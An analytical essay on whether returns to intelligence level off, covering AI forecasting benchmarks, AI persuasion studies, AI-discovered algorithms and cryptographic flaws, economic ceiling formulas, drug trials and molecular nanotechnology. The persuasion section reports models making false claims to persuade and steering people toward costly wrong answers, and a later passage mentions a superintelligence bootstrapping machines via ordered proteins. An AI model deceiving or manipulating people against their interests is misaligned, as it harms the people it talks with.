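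AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that, on 464 questions, leading language models had better Brier scores than a crowd of human forecasters but did significantly worse than superforecasters. Superforecasters also led in October 2025 on ForecastBench, a test that uses questions about events that haven't happened yet. They scored 0.081 (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025), and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (Longterm Wiki, *ForecastBench*, 2026).

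By July 2026, AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a difference like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For two entries from xAI, the figures were 16% and 15%. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament (Hindustan Times). In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

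Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, which should be a fairer test. Still, ForecastBench is better evidence than the tests behind earlier claims that AI had caught up. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, those tests used questions whose answers were already known, so information about the outcomes could have leaked in.

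Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the results for 527 forecasters, human and AI. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. On these questions, even the best human and AI forecasters seem to add little to the market price.

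But markets can leave room for improvement too. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That would be hard to do if every price were as accurate as possible. Luck may have played a large part, though, since this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. A trader can also profit from a few bad prices even when most are very good.

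### Would considering more causes help?

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) argues that prediction has real limits but that people may not be close to them. Its main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that Philip Tetlock ran. Few of the superforecasters were experts on the questions, but they beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

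One reason was that they considered more ways an event could happen. Bill Flack, for example, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. He first checked whether it would still be detectable years after Arafat's death. Then he listed the ways it could have got there. Israel or Palestinian rivals might have poisoned Arafat, or someone might have contaminated the body later to implicate Israel. Each extra possibility made a positive test more likely.

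Sotala notes that people usually consider only about three causes when they imagine how a situation will unfold. A computer could track thousands, and could pursue many lines of research at once, sharing findings between them. Superforecasters did much better than other forecasters without considering vastly more factors, so he thinks even a moderate increase in the number of factors might bring large gains.

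That last step is doubtful, because superforecasters may owe much of their success to avoiding common mistakes such as overconfidence, and those gains run out once the mistakes are gone. Tracking thousands of causes helps only if there is evidence about how each one works. Sotala himself quotes a thought experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No analysis of politics could have revealed their sex in advance. Sotala answers, following Tetlock, that forecasters may still be able to predict the consequences of an event they could not foresee. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, a good forecaster could estimate how likely the Taliban were to hand over Osama bin Laden.

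Today's AI forecasters work much as Sotala imagined. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who has worked with Preseen, describes AI doing in half an hour what would take its author a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. The Hindustan Times adds that developers can test an AI's predictions of a past event using only information available beforehand, then change its instructions and test it again. Human analysts can't repeat a forecast this way because they remember the outcome.

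AI forecasting systems are about level with superforecasters. If only a lack of breadth and practice held people back, we might expect the systems to be far ahead. That they aren't is some evidence that there is little room to do better than superforecasters on standard questions, but it isn't strong evidence, because the systems still make avoidable mistakes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that they can't open some web pages that people can read, are sometimes overconfident, and sometimes misapply the rules of probability.

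Prediction may have more room to improve on conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a government cut police funding. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions about a year earlier, and that experts think it still trails the best superforecasters at them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events has held so far. The best teams of people might be near the ceiling on standard questions, though ordinary forecasters plainly were not. But AI has only just matched those teams. If they are near the limit, AI's scores should level off soon after passing theirs. The prediction will have failed if AI clearly outperforms a new group of superforecasters.

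### Changing people's minds

Persuasion has no agreed score, so researchers usually measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%. Making models bigger helped less. The researchers estimated that models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions about 1.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

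If that trend continued, a million times as much computing power would add about ten points. This looks like diminishing returns, at least to larger models trained in the same way. But better training had a large effect without a larger model, so the trend doesn't show a ceiling. The most persuasive models also made more false claims, so some of their advantage came from saying things that an honest person would not.

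Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it had no clear advantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An experiment published in 2025 by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to testing this. They paid people for correct quiz answers while either a person or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude succeeded more often, even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus for doing well. It also did better when arguing for wrong answers, which cost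 the quiz takers money.

This counts against the prediction, but not decisively. The human persuaders were not trained professionals, and it is much easier to mislead someone about a quiz question than to talk them into giving away their savings. The experiments show that it is possible to be more persuasive than ordinary people are in short conversations with strangers, and far better models have appeared since. But it remains unclear from these experiments how much an even better persuader could achieve with someone who has strong reasons to refuse or who stops listening.

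## What the algorithms AI found in 2026 show about hard problems

Forecasting is hard because information is missing, and persuasion is hard because the other person can refuse. Finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is hard because of the amount of work, even though the map contains all the information needed. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and adding a twenty-first multiplies that number by 20.

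Computational complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Some writers have used it to argue that no mind could get far ahead of ours. For example, if we designed a device by trying every combination of choices, and each added choice doubled the work, a million times our computing power would let us handle only about 20 more choices. This limit would come from the problems themselves, so it would apply even without the physical limits on computing.

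The writer Ramez Naam gave chemistry as an example. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation needed grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that some mathematical problems will always be too hard for computers, so people who can push back the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work".

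Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes them both and lays out the steps their argument needs. Most tasks that matter must be computationally hard, and hard tasks must be solvable only when they are small. The most capable agent must then be able to solve only slightly larger tasks than everyone else. Those larger tasks must bring only slightly larger rewards, and the extra rewards must never add up to much. Branwen thinks each step is doubtful or false, and the argument fails if any step does.

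### Worst cases and good-enough answers

Like most limits on computation, this kind of hardness usually concerns the worst cases, and the cases people meet in practice can be much easier. The round-trip problem is a textbook hard problem, yet mathematicians have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 points. Branwen also describes planning software that turns its task into a logic puzzle and has solved puzzles with over a million variables and a hundred million conditions.

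An approximate answer is often enough. By 2007, people had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. This is a good reply to Naam, because complexity didn't stop people from finding an excellent route. But it also supports the view that returns level off, because no mind, however intelligent, could shorten that tour by more than about one part in 2,000.

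Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as how long a particular machine takes for each step. If the work doubles with each item, a machine that is a million times faster gains only those 20 extra items. But if the work grows as the square of the number of items, the faster machine can handle 1,000 times as many, and if it grows as the cube, 100 times as many. Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, adds that machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not quick solutions to every hard problem.

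Branwen's last main reply is that a small edge can decide a contest. Someone who wins 55% of games will win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time, and one of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time. A shipping company that makes its routes 1% or 2% more efficient may gain a lot on its rivals, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. But winning by a small edge doesn't show that there is much more to achieve, as with the sprinter who wins every race by a hundredth of a second.

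Branwen also notes that experts might be wrong about how hard a problem is, since many of their beliefs about hardness are unproved conjectures. He puts this first in his list of ways around a hard problem, which he orders roughly from least to most important in practice. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems showed that experts had been wrong about several famous problems.

### Two exponents come down

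The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Researchers worked on both for decades without lowering either exponent. They came to assume that nobody could, and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

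Both assumptions were false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. To see what this is worth, we can divide the old number of steps by the new one, for a list of a billion numbers and a network of a million points:

3SUM: (10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017

Shortest paths: (10⁶)^0.0005 ≈ 1.007

So the gains are about 1.7% and 0.7%. If the old methods took a year, the new ones would finish about six days sooner in the first case and two and a half days sooner in the second.

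In practice the new algorithms would not finish sooner, because these figures leave out the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Even if the constant were only 2, the new 3SUM method would be faster only for lists of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the original algorithm by accident. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve the problem, in one session with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm.

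Researchers had already proved that a fast way to find triangles in certain networks would lead to fast methods for other problems, including 3SUM and shortest paths. They took this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard. When one new algorithm found them quickly, the same proofs gave faster methods for dozens of the other problems.

Finding the triangles amounts to multiplying two long, thin matrices (grids of numbers) and reading off some of the entries in the result. The fast methods for multiplying matrices computed every entry, including those that weren't needed. Don Coppersmith published an algorithm in 1982 that splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces. The new algorithm starts from his and skips the pieces that don't contribute to any needed entry.

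The ingredients had therefore been available for more than forty years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other formulas, without success. Many researchers had considered the triangle problem one of the most reliably hard in the field, but their long failure to solve it faster turned out to be weak evidence that nobody could.

The new exponents don't show how much faster the algorithms could get, either. Any method for 3SUM has to read all n numbers, so the best possible exponent is somewhere between 1 and 1.9992. Ignoring constant factors, the best possible method for a billion numbers could be anywhere from 1.7% faster to a billion times faster than the textbook one.

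### More switches than atoms

Another problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule mentions at most three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that the work must grow about as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

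In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle small enough to solve by hand. Its two rules are that switch 1 or switch 2 must be on, and that switch 2 or switch 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both. Counting them would be easier if the rules shared no switch, because we could then count the settings for each rule separately and multiply.

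The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of switches 2 and 3, in which T is the share of switch 3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, the puzzle splits in two, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. For any T, the formula for the count gives 5 − 2T. The line's height of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to trace it back to T = 0 and get 5, the answer to the original puzzle. Large puzzles need more complicated curves, and most of the computation goes into calculating their slopes.

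Dias and Lima also worked out that, in puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, OpenAI's best guarantee improves on trying every setting only if the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has 266 binary digits.

Anthropic's algorithm is less extreme. Majdoddin modified it (*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, 2026) so that, on puzzles with as many rules as switches, it would start to beat the best earlier methods at about 2⁴²⁰ rules instead of 2³³⁸⁵⁸. But Majdoddin calculated that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat those methods on 3-SAT in general below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. Better engineering won't make this approach useful, though a different approach might be.

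The experts were wrong about the exponential time hypothesis, but not by much. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results derived from that hypothesis survive in a slightly weaker form if a more cautious hypothesis from 1990 is true. Under the 1990 hypothesis, no method could reduce the work of solving 3-SAT even to 2 to the power n^0.99. For any puzzle someone might want to solve, 3-SAT's worst cases are about as hard as they seemed before.

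### A proven limit for the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Engineers use it in phones, medical scanners and much else. Since the 1960s they have relied on the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n × log n operations for n samples.

*A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound* (Yao and Liu, 2026) gave a method that takes about n × (log n)^0.997 operations, compared with about n × log n for the old method. For about a million samples (2²⁰), log n is 20 in base 2, so the new method saves about 0.9%, ignoring constant factors. One could easily have concluded that the old method was almost as good as possible.

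Later in November, OpenAI published a far better method. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, it predicts many of the output values cheaply and then corrects the errors. The number of operations can come as close as we like to growing as n × √(log n). For 2²⁰ samples, the greatest possible saving is:

20 ÷ √20 = √20 ≈ 4.5 times

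That saving again excludes constant factors, and it grows very slowly with the length of the recording. A tenfold saving would require a recording of 2¹⁰⁰ samples, or about 10³⁰. An ordinary computer already transforms a million samples in a small fraction of a second, so few users would notice even the full saving.

OpenAI also proved that linear circuits, the usual kind of method, need at least a constant times n × √(log n) steps to compute the transform exactly. Each step in a linear circuit multiplies two earlier values by fixed numbers and adds the results. Returns to intelligence on this task therefore level off, because no designer, however intelligent, can find a linear circuit whose number of steps grows more slowly than this.

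The proof doesn't cover every way of getting a useful answer. If a recording contains only a few loud frequencies, engineers can find those without computing the rest. This fits Branwen's reply that people can often change a problem instead of solving it in its hardest form.

OpenAI's work on multiplying square matrices showed that experts can also be too optimistic. The textbook method takes about n³ operations for two n-by-n matrices, and many theorists had hoped to bring the exponent down to 2, the lowest value not yet ruled out. In October OpenAI showed that methods could get arbitrarily close to 2.25, and in November it proved that none could go below that. Kasanmascheff reports that Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a limit above 2.

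### What a hard proof is worth

These results were extraordinary intellectual achievements, but almost none of them makes anything run faster. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes an even starker example. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one step in the matrix multiplication paper answered a question open since the early 1970s: how large does a circuit have to be to tell whether a list contains duplicates? OpenAI hadn't announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had realised how important it was.

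A problem's difficulty is a poor guide to the value of solving it. The standard shipping container is only a steel box, but it cut the cost of loading a ship by more than nine-tenths. Famous open problems in mathematics are also unrepresentative of the world's problems, since they became famous partly because everyone who tried to solve them failed. AI's success with them is strong evidence that machines can find ideas that the best people missed, but much weaker evidence about how many diseases those machines could cure.

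Cryptography is different because its practical value depends directly on some problems being hard. Suppose that breaking a code takes 10³⁸ steps and the best-equipped attacker can manage 10²⁴. A method that needs only 10³⁰ steps is a hundred million times faster, but the attacker still can't read anything. One that needs 10²³ would let the attacker read every message. A series of small improvements may therefore have no practical value until one of them brings the number of steps within the attacker's reach.

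On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reports that researchers came across these long-standing weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how close the findings are to a working attack.

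The US National Security Agency nevertheless described the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. By contrast, making 3SUM 1.7% easier did not require anyone to replace software.

How much such a discovery helps an attacker also depends on how quickly everyone else switches to newer encryption standards, which use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the two companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Once everyone has switched, a way to break the old codes will be useful only for reading old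 messages. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

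## Whether experiments, time and materials cap what intelligence can achieve

A better algorithm is ready to use once somebody has written it down and checked it, but somebody still has to make a better drug, give it to patients and wait for the results. Amodei proposed asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The answer can change with the timescale. Particle physicists who lack data may gain little from extra intelligence this year, but a lot over twenty years if it helps them build a bigger accelerator.

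Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies. He doubts both that it would transform the world within days and that it would add very little. He lists five things that would hold it back. Experiments on cells and animals take a minimum amount of time, and many must run in sequence because each depends on the last one's results. Some questions need data that nobody has. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no mind could predict them much better than we do now. People impose limits through laws, habits and their right to refuse. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

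Amodei thinks only the laws of physics are absolute limits. He expects the other four to hold AI back at first, and AI to find more ways around them over time. For example, biologists who now wait months for an animal experiment might find a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish.

In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them. That is a good objection to the view that they are permanent, which Amodei mostly doesn't hold. The lack of proof that there is no way round them also isn't evidence that there is one.

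### Discoveries that could have come sooner

Amodei, who used to work in biology, thinks the returns to intelligence in that field are high. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck or a huge number of experiments. Many could also have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

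The example is weaker than it looks, because progress during those 25 years depended on new data as well as clever ideas. In 2005, biologists matched pieces of bacterial DNA to the DNA of known viruses and worked out that bacteria use CRISPR against viruses. They could do this only because other people had spent years sequencing viruses. A smarter biologist in 1990 would have had far fewer viral sequences to compare.

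Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10. He is even open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These views can both hold if some experiments cannot be shortened, even though a thousand years in ten is the same average rate as a hundred in one. For example, if every discovery needed three years of experiments, a laboratory with enough equipment could pursue a thousand discoveries side by side and have them all after three years, but it would have none after one year.

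### A formula with a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, describe the same idea with a formula that economists often use. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, much as a meal needs both a cook and a recipe. Work counts as intelligence if people can do it remotely, so surgery counts as physical however much thought it takes. The formula is:

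Y = [aIʳ + (1 − a)Pʳ]^(1/r)

Y is output, I is the intelligence input, P is the physical input, and a is the weight on intelligence. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). When the elasticity is zero, neither input can replace the other, and output equals the smaller of the two.

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that I and P both start at 1, so that Y is 1 as well. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r is −1 and the formula becomes:

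Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

As I grows without limit, 0.5/I approaches zero and Y approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so unlimited intelligence would only double output. If the elasticity is 0.8, r is −0.25 and Y approaches 0.5⁻⁴ = 16. If the elasticity is 1 or more, output has no ceiling. At exactly 1, a hundredfold increase in intelligence makes output ten times as large, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it a hundred times as large.

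Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity at 0.6, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They took the figure from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machinery, assuming that machinery resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The comparison is loose because factory workers do physical as well as mental work.

The ceiling also depends on the weight of the physical input. In their main simulation, Kording and Marinescu use an illustrative weight of 0.2 rather than 0.5. The table shows the ceiling for both weights, at elasticities across the range they try.

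| Elasticity of substitution | Ceiling on output if the physical weight is 0.5 | Ceiling on output if the physical weight is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 625 |
| 0.9 | 512 | About 2 million |
| 1 or more | None | None |

So the formula is consistent with returns leveling off either near the human level or far above it, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured.

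These limits will also be hard to measure. When intelligence and other inputs have equal weights, doubling intelligence raises output by 33% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, by 39% if it is 0.8, and by 41% if it is 1. An economist who studied a doubling would have to distinguish a 39% gain from a 41% gain to know whether output was capped at 16 times its starting level or had no cap.

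Even a precise measurement of the elasticity would apply only to present technology. Video calls, for example, have replaced some business flights. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity over time. They still conclude that physical inputs will prevent AI from causing runaway economic growth, citing the modest effect of computers and chatbots on productivity so far. But their formula has a ceiling only because they assume an elasticity below 1, so it can't be evidence that the real ceiling is low.

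### When only some of the work speeds up

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar mathematics to research. He treats a research project as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. In this model, how much AI speeds up progress depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the project.

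In his main example the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, which makes research like a journey in stages, where the total time is the sum of the times for each stage. About a third of research spending goes on machines, buildings and materials rather than people. Suppose that machines become infinitely good at everything they already do. If a laboratory had divided its budget as well as possible, the machines' tasks were taking up a third of the time as well as a third of the money. Removing that third of the time makes the project 1.5 times as fast. Spending the freed money on the remaining tasks makes those 1.5 times as fast too:

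1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

So infinitely capable machines would slightly more than double the rate of progress. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the rate would rise by 44%.

Jones gets much larger numbers when AI also takes over the tasks that people do now. If machines were infinitely good at all their tasks, the greatest possible increase in the rate of progress would be:

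1 ÷ (⅔ × share of human tasks still left to people)²

If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks humans do, progress can be at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over half, the limit is 9 times, and if it takes over 90%, 225 times. By the same formula, taking over 99% would raise the limit to 22,500 times. Making an AI better at the tasks it already does can therefore speed up progress much less than getting it to do the few remaining tasks.

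Jones took the elasticity of 0.5 from earlier work in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor measured how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The typical value was about 0.5. This is better evidence than a figure from manufacturing, but it comes from differences between human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a machine far outside that range. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but our understanding of economics, his own field, has not improved by anything like the same factor.

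He expects the effects to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics and software, where almost all the work is thinking, a superintelligence might speed up progress enormously. The proofs and algorithms that AI found in 2026 fit this expectation. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, progress might speed up only modestly. Health has a further bottleneck, because someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

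Jones's limits apply to the speed of research, not to what it can eventually achieve. A field that progresses 2.25 times as fast does 90 years of work in 40. The limits also apply to a fixed amount of spending, and a society that AI had made richer could spend more.

### Building more of what is scarce

The ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's formula is proportional to the physical input, P. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the ceiling is twice P, so ten times as many factories, laboratories and robots would raise it from 2 to 20. If an AI can design machines that build more machines, it can raise the ceiling by increasing P.

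Kording and Marinescu treat the growth of physical capital as too slow to matter much. The stock of physical capital in the United States has grown by about 3.4% a year since 1987, so it doubles every 21 years. They put the price of an average industrial robot at more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a halving roughly every 13 years. By comparison, the price of getting AI to do a given task halves about every six months.

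But those figures show how fast people have built things when human workers had to do most of the building. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. Binder calculates that the system's capacity could double within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. That much growth from humanity's current power use would take up nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

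Growth at that speed would soon reach a limit, but the limit is thousands of times above today's level. The weak point is the assumption of abundant robot labour, because people would first have to build the robots at something closer to today's pace. So slow physical growth looks more like a delay than a ceiling, at least for things robots can make. Robots can't make more time, though, and drug trials show how much that matters.

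### Waiting for a drug trial

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, in a Phase 3 trial. Phase 3 is usually the last stage of testing before approval, and the company calls this the first such trial of a drug discovered with generative AI. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a target protein to choosing the molecule. Testing in people began around the end of 2021, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

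On that schedule, tests in people will have taken about eight years. A superintelligence that picked the same molecule in an afternoon would have saved a year and a half.

A more capable designer might also have picked a better molecule, and this could matter far more than speed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, mostly because they don't work well enough or aren't safe. If a superintelligence could raise the success rate from one in ten to five in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, even if each took as long as before.

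Better drugs may also need shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers have to study many patients to tell whether there is any benefit. The number of patients needed generally falls with the square of the effect. If a drug lowers blood pressure by ten points instead of five, a trial needs about a quarter as many people to detect the effect.

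Amodei uses the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how fast testing can go. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Amodei thinks they could arguably have approved it after about two months. But the trials went quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. A vaccine against a rare disease would have taken much longer to test, however well it worked.

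Enrolling more patients can also replace some of the waiting. Suppose one in a hundred people in a trial has a stroke each year, and researchers need to see 200 strokes to judge the drug. This takes five years with 4,000 patients and one year with 20,000. But the one-year trial would not reveal a side effect that appears only in the fifth year of treatment.

A drug against ageing has the same problem on a larger scale. Amodei hopes for a reliable measure of how fast someone is ageing, so that researchers could judge a treatment within months rather than decades. Such shortcuts have gone wrong before. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. A trial that counted deaths found that some of the drugs were killing people.

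A superintelligence might find better measures, or simulate the body so well that most trials became unnecessary. But doctors could learn to trust those methods only by comparing them with results in real patients, so the first treatments would still take a long time to test, though much later ones might not.

### Machines that build molecule by molecule

The standard example of what a superintelligence might achieve by thought alone is a machine that builds things out of individual molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in his 1991 doctoral thesis that factories could shrink to the scale of molecules, with belts, gears and arms that put each piece in place. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desktop, that would turn simple gases such as propane into precisely built products. If the machine could also build a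 copy of itself, there would soon be a great many of them.

The example is popular because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and molecules, so a sufficiently capable mind might be able to design the whole thing without experiments. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence with only internet access could begin by ordering proteins from laboratories, then use them to build more advanced machines.

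In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023), a computational physicist and blogger, looks at how far researchers have got in building with diamond-like materials at the molecular scale. One group set out in the early 2000s to build a molecular factory from these materials. The group planned to place a few atoms, then assemble complicated structures, then do so on a large scale, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to sell factories by 2030.

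Nearly all of the group's work was theoretical. In one paper, it simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool that small can't grip anything by friction, so it has to bond to the atoms and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and ripping your hand away. The better of two designs failed in four out of five simulations, and the other failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the better design succeeded every time, though titotal finds this hard to believe.

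Only one team tried it in a laboratory. The physicist Philip Moriarty and his colleagues spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of its surface. The probe used to detect the atoms easily loses its sharp tip. On silicon, researchers can usually repair the tip by pushing it into the surface, but diamond is too hard for this, so the team had to move the probe to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They gave up on diamond and had more success with silicon. The calculations about the best tool for diamond had not brought anyone closer to building a factory.

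titotal guessed that molecular factories were at least sixty years away at the rate of research in 2023, if they were possible at all. Early enthusiasts had been far more hopeful. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

Ten months of work by one team is weak evidence about what is ultimately possible, but better evidence that theorists can overlook practical obstacles an experimenter would run into almost at once. Some proposed designs may also be physically impossible. *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a microscopic machine couldn't melt material and squeeze it through a nozzle as a 3D printer does, because heat spreads too quickly at that scale to keep one part much hotter than another. Living cells prove that tiny machines can copy themselves, but they don't prove that anyone can build better ones out of diamond.

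### How many experiments would a very capable designer need?

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that no mind could design nanobots without many new experiments. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works first time, but only because other people have already tested every component on it. Nobody has made and tested comparable components for molecular machines. The laws of physics can't replace this testing, because calculating exactly how a large group of atoms will behave takes far too much computing power. Researchers use approximations instead, which they check against experiments.

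A reply below the post objects that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that a superintelligence could never predict how proteins fold, and reports that people did say this at the time. AlphaFold, which is nowhere near a superintelligence, later did it. The reply adds that a designer has an easier job than AlphaFold had, because the designer can choose molecules whose behaviour is unusually easy to predict, whereas AlphaFold had to work with the proteins evolution had produced.

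This is a strong reply to anyone who treats a difficult calculation as an impossible one. It is less convincing about experiments, because AlphaFold needed a large collection of structures from laboratories, and no such collection exists for diamond-like machines. The reply's point about choosing predictable molecules seems more promising for protein machines, for which there is plenty of data.

Another commenter quotes Drexler's own answer, from his book *Radical Abundance*. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them, and they still find the strength of a grade of steel by looking it up or pulling on a sample until it breaks, rather than by working it out from the laws of physics. A designer can succeed with incomplete knowledge by choosing designs that don't depend on what is unknown. The comparison supports both sides, though, because the strengths that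 engineers look up had to be measured by breaking many samples.

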